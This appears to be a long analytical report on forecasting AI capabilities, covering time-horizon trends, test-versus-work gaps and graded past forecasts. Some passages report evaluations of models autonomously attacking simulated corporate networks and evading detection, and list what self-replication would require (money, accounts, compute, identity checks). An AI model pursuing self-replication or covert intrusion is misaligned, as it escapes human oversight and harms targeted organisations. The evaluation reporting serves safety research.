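| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had to succeed on the first try, a model would need 98.4% reliability per step to solve it in 60% of runs, and 96.3% to solve it in 30%. The two models' reliability per step could therefore differ by only about two percentage points. With ten runs each, the difference in their solve rates could also be chance.

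Both Mythos Preview results come from a later version of the model than the one AISI first tested. The earlier version completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. A forecaster who counts only new model names would miss an improvement like this.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

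Success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but speed and cost still do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. Twelve successes in a row also leave some doubt about reliability, since a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time.

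The jump from no solutions to a perfect score makes progress look more sudden than it was. A range counts as solved only when the agent finishes the whole attack, so a model that nearly succeeds gets the same score as one that gets nowhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares two of the same models on 226 separate challenges involving real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), a large improvement that still left most of the challenges unsolved.

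Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits of the Zero Energy result. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid being caught. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens, and AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the Astra models can do.

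Adding human defenders would make the test more realistic but harder to repeat. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note that such exercises cost much more and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. They still consider these exercises necessary because agents have become too capable for the simpler settings. Forecasters will find it harder to draw a trend from the scores, since a change could come from the defenders as well as the model.

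AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. It repeatedly revised its forecasts of hacking ability upwards during 2026, and by December it had seen no sign that the acceleration was slowing.

### Using a screen and a mouse

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks, including some far from programming. It found 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, competition mathematics and programming, doubling every two to six months.

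Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR took them from the benchmarks OSWorld, in which an agent works from screenshots, and WebArena, in which it uses websites through the code behind each page. But the computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate to those in the other fields.

If two skills grow at the same rate, the gap in level corresponds to a fixed delay:

delay = d × log₂ r

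Here d is the doubling time and r is how many times shorter the slower skill's horizon is. If r is 50 and d is four months, the delay is about 23 months, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was roughly two years behind. The delay is not very sensitive to errors in r. Raising r from 40 to 100 lengthens it only from 21 to 27 months, while raising d from four months to six adds nearly a year.

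METR estimated many of these horizons from much less data than it had from its own tests. Public leaderboards often give only a model's overall score, and one score cannot determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its software tasks.

Some figures from 2025 show how this works. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people succeed on about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time succeeded on just over 40%. Suppose every task took 112 seconds and an agent completed 40% of them. With k at 0.86, the value implied by METR's software results, the horizon would be

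112 / 1.5^(1/0.86) = 70 seconds

The 1.5 is the ratio of failures to successes, 60 to 40. If success falls with task length at a different rate on screen tasks than in programming, this figure is wrong, and we can't tell from the overall score whether that is the case.

On METR's trend, a horizon of two minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would reach about an hour by November 2026. An agent with an hour's horizon would complete about 95% of two-minute tasks, far above the human score on OSWorld. A score that high would confirm that agents had overtaken people on short computer tasks. But it would hardly help distinguish a one-hour horizon from a five-hour one, because OSWorld, like AISI's hacking suite, has too few long tasks.

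Computer use may also improve less smoothly than the trend suggests. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. When one fault causes most failures, fixing it can raise the score abruptly. But inaccurate clicks cannot fully explain the gap, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they did not have to work from images.

### Skills that do not fit the pattern

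Driving improves far more slowly. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. When growth rates differ this much, the gap between skills keeps widening, so one does not trail the other by a fixed delay. Over three years, a skill that doubles every four months grows about 500-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold.

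Some skills have no meaningful time horizon. In tests of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, but video length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

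Other abilities require several skills. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark meant to detect whether AI systems are becoming able to replicate themselves without help. To keep a copy of itself running, an agent would need money, accounts and computing power as well as technical skill. An agent that could rent a server but could not pass the identity check for a payment account would still fail. The whole ability therefore arrives only when its slowest part does, and it can be far away even when the average score on the parts is high. If only one part is missing, the whole ability can arrive suddenly.

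### Could anyone have predicted the order?

Agents' programming and hacking skills arrived before their ability to use a screen. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in 2023 could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience. The report also found that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

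Forecasters had good reason to expect hacking ability to follow programming ability closely, because both involve reading code, running commands and correcting mistakes over many steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, forecasters can use the programming trend to estimate a new model's hacking ability before anyone has tested it.

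The late arrival of computer use was harder to foresee from human experience. Most office workers find clicking through a menu easier than writing a program, but AI learned to program first. The time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well within programming, but it poorly predicts which of two different skills an agent will learn first. Agents could search texts that would take a person days to read while still failing at two-minute computer tasks.

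Once METR had measured the levels in 2025, forecasters could more easily predict the order in which skills would arrive over the next year or two, because they only had to assume that the skills would keep growing at similar rates. But METR had few benchmarks with short horizons, and said it did not know whether the skills those benchmarks tested would catch up or stagnate. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would make growth across fields look more uniform than it is.

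The dates were much harder to predict than the order. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every eight months, which implies less than threefold growth in a year. Its estimate three months later implied nearly sixfold growth, and the next models exceeded that pace.

An overall measure of AI progress helps little with either problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, so it can show whether models in general are improving faster, but not which skills are responsible. The speed-up Epoch AI found on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics. This is a reason to forecast earlier dates for hacking, which draws on programming, but a much weaker reason to do so for computer use or driving.

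## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Agents do much better on tests than on the work companies give them. In 2026, the tasks they could complete inside OpenAI were roughly ten to forty times shorter than test results implied. But their success on paid freelance projects has risen at least as fast as their test scores, so their performance on real work may lag their test performance by only a year or two. A forecaster predicting when a real event will happen, such as an agent running a firm's payroll, has to decide how much delay to add to the date that test results suggest.

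### Why a test is easier than a job

METR's tasks need no background, and a program can score the result. Jobs are rarely like this. An engineer told to speed up a slow website may need to know what a colleague tried last year, which customers complained and how much downtime the manager will accept. Perhaps nobody has written any of this down.

When Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's method, they listed other ways its tests differ from real work, which Witkin quotes at length in *Against the METR graph*. Agents in the tests never have to cooperate or compete with others. They seldom have to economise on a scarce resource, one mistake seldom ruins the task, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main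 result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure doesn't show what agents can do now.

Automatic scoring can also miss problems that an employer would notice. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole. It also found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, would reject about half of older agents' code changes that had passed an automatic test.

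If maintainers rejected half of agents' changes on tasks of every length, agents would not reach 80% acceptance at any length, so they would have no 80% time horizon however often they passed the test. This measure is too harsh on agents, because maintainers also reject some of the code that people write. But forecasts of when agents will maintain software alone should still start from the share of changes that maintainers accept.

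### Tasks that call for judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that a program cannot easily score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

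Newsroom America also reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the count of zero useful designs, unless METR's bar is lower than what would be useful in practice. Either way, the count misses progress, because if designs improve steadily, the number above a fixed mark stays at zero until models get close to it, then climbs quickly. The ratings are therefore a better basis for a forecast.

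A program can score thousands of runs overnight, but a researcher may need hours to rate one design, and two researchers may disagree. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks that need such ratings to remain difficult to establish.

Similarly, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based the comparison with Fable 5.1 mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

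Training probably explains part of the split, since reinforcement learning depends on scoring every attempt. What companies choose to train for matters too. Epoch AI found a speed-up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on that setup. But it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a real change.

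### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how the company's own researchers use agents. Agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article about OpenAI's figures, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. An average success rate across such different tasks therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents' ability. If these were the only two types, agents would succeed on 68% of tasks if four in five were checks on training runs, but on only 36% if one in five was.

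Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the agents' success rate. They may also delegate more ambitious work as agents improve, which lowers the rate, so it could stay flat for a year even if the agents got much better.

Agents can be useful even if they fail half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves 83 minutes on average, or about an hour after subtracting the checking time. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

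METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on how much a better model helps its users. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The better model made people faster at a realistic task, but METR could score the result by timing the script, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that needs judgment.

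### How large is the gap?

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. The comparison requires a test-based horizon for each model. METR's earlier suite could not measure the newest models reliably, so Naam uses horizons converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

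The table shows how many times longer various horizons are than the horizon on real work inside each company, all at 80% success. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply.

| Horizon compared with real work | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Test-based, for the company's own model | 33 times | 41 times |
| Test-based, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
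| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Naam puts the test-based horizon of the best model on 1 September at 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest measure of the gap between tests and work because they compare each model with itself.

Naam reports that some critics object to the use of ECI. METR's November result allows a check that doesn't use the index. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon should be about a fifth of that, or eight hours. This is less than a third of the 26.7 hours converted from ECI, so the conversion probably exaggerates what the best models can do, and the ratios of 133 and 177 are too high. But eight hours is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and the choice of index cannot explain a gap this large.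 Part of the gap may be due to OpenAI's staff using weaker models for some of the period.

Other critics suggest that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Such a lead could affect a forecast of when the first agent anywhere will do a particular job, but it wouldn't change the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with work inside those companies. Anthropic would have to be five doublings ahead to cancel a 33-fold gap, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. METR's October assessment cannot show whether it is that far ahead because of Anthropic's redactions, and without figures like OpenAI's there is little reason to assume so.

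The reply about impossible tasks is much stronger. Some real tasks can't be completed by anyone, perhaps because the data do not exist or the idea does not work, whereas at least one person has finished most of METR's tasks. Suppose 15% of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94). On METR's curve, a 94% horizon is one-fifth as long as an 80% horizon, so a 33-fold gap would shrink to about sevenfold. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

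The same 15% of impossible tasks would affect the 50% horizon much less, shortening it by only a third. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon on real work of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's test. The horizon on METR's test is about 17 times as long, or 11 times after allowing for the impossible tasks. The 15% is only an illustration. To find the true share, OpenAI could ask people to attempt a sample of the tasks that agents failed.

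Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than test trends predict. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain this, because it would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Researchers may have been handing over harder work as the agents improved. Four months is also a very short period, barely more than one doubling even at METR's latest pace.

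### Is the gap a delay or a limit?

If horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests, a 33-fold gap between them amounts to a constant delay of about 18 months. Todd (2026) takes the opposite side of the debate in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* but gives a similar estimate, that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. Todd and Naam therefore disagree more about how fast agents are catching up than about how far behind they are.

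The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Going from a 50% horizon of a little over two hours to one of 40 hours on real work takes about four doublings. That would take 15 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 29 months if each takes seven.

Todd expects fast growth because verifiability is a matter of degree. Developers can use the same training methods when success is harder to check, but the training takes longer. Models also transfer some of what they learn on checkable tasks to other work. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

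In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores on the same index of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

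If success on these projects falls as steeply with project length as it does on METR's programming tasks, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means the horizon grew nearly 50-fold in 13 months. At METR's latest pace, it would have grown about 12-fold. The conversion is rough, and some of the rise may have come from fixing a few faults that spoiled many projects at once. But agents clearly also improved on work that a program cannot score.

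Freelance projects are still easier than most jobs in one respect, because the client has to explain the work to a stranger, which gives the agent much of the context that an employee would have to find out. The index is therefore better evidence for forecasts about contract work than for forecasts about replacing staff. Even with the client's explanation, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly three-fifths of the projects.

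### How errors in human times move a date

A separate problem for forecasts of test results is that METR does not know exactly how long its tasks take people. Its method treats each task's human time as exact, though the figure may come from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis took this uncertainty into account and changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

The horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the times from successful attempts, but a task that many people fail is probably longer than those times suggest. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

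An error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon equals 1.2 doublings, so it would move a predicted date by about four months at METR's latest pace. The effect of a 10% error in the doubling time grows the further ahead the date is. It would move the date for work-year tasks, about 20 months away at the same pace, by two months. The two errors have the same effect at 12 doublings, more than three years away. For nearer dates, the error in the current horizon matters more.

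This reassurance holds only if the errors do not grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than its times suggest, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Witkin suspects that people with the right expertise would finish the long tasks much sooner than the outside testers did. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were five to 18 times faster than those testers. Witkin also objects that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it offered bonuses for speed.

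If experts needed only a fifth of METR's recorded time on the long tasks, and the short times were correct, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would fall from 5.3 hours to about one. The average doubling time between the early GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would rise from 4.9 months to 7.7, which would push back every later forecast date. But METR's short times are also too long. In recordings of tasks that took five to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Correcting both would change the doubling time less than correcting the long times alone.

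### Ability has no natural scale

Lewis argues that all measures of AI ability lack a meaningful unit. Even perfect data on how long tasks take humans would not resolve this objection. A forecaster has to infer a skill from a test score, then use that skill to predict whatever matters outside the test. Rankings usually hold through both steps, but ratios may not. Someone who gets six questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

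Time horizons have the same problem, because we can't tell from METR's data whether each extra hour or each doubling is an equal gain in ability. The move from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI if we count by hours, but less than a fifth of the progress between the early GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 if we count by doublings.

ECI has the same problem. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve as ability rises, and this assumption determines how much ability each gain represents. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and give different units. Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the 2024 speed-up in both ECI and time horizons may be an artefact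 of test design. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems.

The scale used to extrapolate scores can change a forecast by months. The Remote Labor Index rose by 38.8 percentage points in 13 months, and at that rate it would reach 80% after another 13. It would reach 80% in about seven months if the logarithm of the odds of success rose steadily instead. That happens when time horizons grow exponentially and success rates follow METR's curve.

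How reliable an agent must be also depends on the job. An autopilot that fails one time in a hundred is useless, so gains matter only above 99% reliability. In scientific research, an agent that makes a discovery on one attempt in a hundred could be very valuable. The same trend in test scores can therefore imply an early date for one event and a late date for another.

Lewis's objection matters least for forecasts of events that people can observe directly, such as maintainers accepting 80% of an agent's code changes. A forecaster can extrapolate the acceptance rate without deciding how much ability it represents. To predict such an event from METR's trend, the forecaster must estimate the time horizon it requires. Based on OpenAI's data, this horizon may be ten or more times longer than the job.

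## What have forecasters predicted, and how accurate were they?

People made public forecasts of AI abilities well before agents were useful, and enough deadlines have passed to grade some of those forecasts. Most forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, came close on most tests in 2025, and underestimated progress again in 2026. A smaller group who expected very fast progress overestimated it in 2025. Almost none of these forecasters gave a date by which agents would cause harm.

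### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes are known. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

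| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column puts the chance of all four results at about 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. This exaggerates the failure because the results were not independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. None of the four results involved an agent.

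The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI but further off for climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

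### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast five AI test scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part, mostly recruited through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group leaned towards predicting fast progress.

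| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

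Two of the starting scores were soon out of date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement.

Forecasters underestimated progress on hacking and overestimated it on software. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast implied that the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) would triple, but they grew more than eightfold. On SWE-bench Verified, a software test, the median forecast implied that the odds would nearly triple from o3's score, but they grew by only two-thirds.

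Epoch AI read the explanations a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some called the test hard without extending its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people pointed out that companies trained their models hard for the test and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Both points were reasonable, but the score had little room left to rise. All the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of its problems.

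Some of the best forecasters also overestimated progress on some tests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives results for the project's own staff, who study scenarios of very fast progress. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were for RE-Bench. All three had predicted faster progress on those tests than happened.

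Survey respondents also predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue times 12. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

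These grades compare medians with outcomes, so they do not show whether the forecasters' intervals were wide enough. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026 on test scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts can be graded after the year ends.

### Forecasts of time horizons for the end of 2026

Nikola, who works at METR, polled colleagues on how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. A recent model at the time, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. These averages imply a median of a little over 20 hours, which one reader thought was far above the trend. The staff also gave a roughly 40% chance that METR would have no comparable number to report, because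 it had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the same quantity. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, with a true value of probably about 40 hours. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra's median was higher because growth might have sped up.

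Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours already represented more than half the growth, measured in doublings, that she had expected for the whole year. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

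Cotra also had a reason to expect that once agents could do week-long tasks, they would soon be able to do much longer ones. A project that takes months often consists of shorter jobs, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the last. Some agents could therefore manage a long project while others did the pieces. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since splitting up a project well can itself take months.

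If the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, Cotra's January median was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the result was at the upper edge of her range. Her March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. On that measurement, the January forecast she withdrew was closer than the March one that replaced it. A newer model could still have a longer horizon by her deadline of 31 December.

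Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast 80% horizons. The longest reported at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

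On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. Nearly all the growth the experts expected by December had therefore appeared within three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, so it already existed when the survey opened, but the panel did not yet have METR's measurement of it.

The panel did worse on a question about longer tasks. It was asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon may already have been about eight hours in November 2026.

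The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. They allowed at least three years for an increase from 3.4 hours to eight, which is only 1.2 doublings. That implies a doubling time of more than two years, while the slowest trend METR had published was a doubling every seven months. The experts seem to have extended the trend for their December forecast but not when they estimated the date for reaching eight hours.

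### AI 2027 against events

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later because delays could be very long.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave median arrival years for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033 and an interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. It is too early to judge these forecasts, and the widest intervals will be hard to prove wrong.

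The scenario's near-term predictions are easier to check. The table uses the grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score reaches 85% by mid-year | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that by October |
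| Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Up to two months behind |
| Agents that order food or fill in spreadsheets appear but struggle to catch on | Correct |
| Coding agents take instructions through Slack or Teams and work more like employees | More independent, but not much used through those programs |
| The leading model is a good hacker | Strong when helping people, but unclear when working alone |

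AISI's tests confirmed the last prediction in 2026, when models solved its simulated company networks on their own. That confirmation came later than the scenario's date. The scenario's descriptions of agents were also good, but some were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, it described agents as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice, without saying how often they would fail.

The AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote most of the scenario, estimated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. It adjusts a predicted date by dividing the number of months between the scenario's publication and that date by 0.65. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, so at this pace, events predicted for the start of 2027 would happen in late 2027. Events predicted for the end of 2027 would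 happen in mid-2029.

The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and a simple average over all 15 gives 75%. Time horizons kept pace with the authors' model but advanced at only two-thirds of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores that had been so low, so some of the apparent catching up may reflect the change in method. The authors thought their early-2026 section on coding had held up well, but that the mid-2026 section, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort, had been less accurate.

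### Why recent forecasts still differ by decades

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

By August, the group preferred to forecast this from how much AI speeds up coding. If the speed-up is u now, an automated coder needs a speed-up of U, and the gain over working without AI doubles every d months, the wait is

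d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months, until spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2, near the low end of the evidence, the wait would be 33 months. The wait also depends heavily on the required speed-up, which is a guess about a situation nobody has seen.

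Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI capable of all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

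Their main reason was METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that progress there was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

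Keeping only the matching simulations works well if the model is roughly right. But this model gave the observation such a low probability that the model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may predict later events poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The observation is also uncertain, since the low end of METR's range for Anthropic's total speed-up was 1.3.

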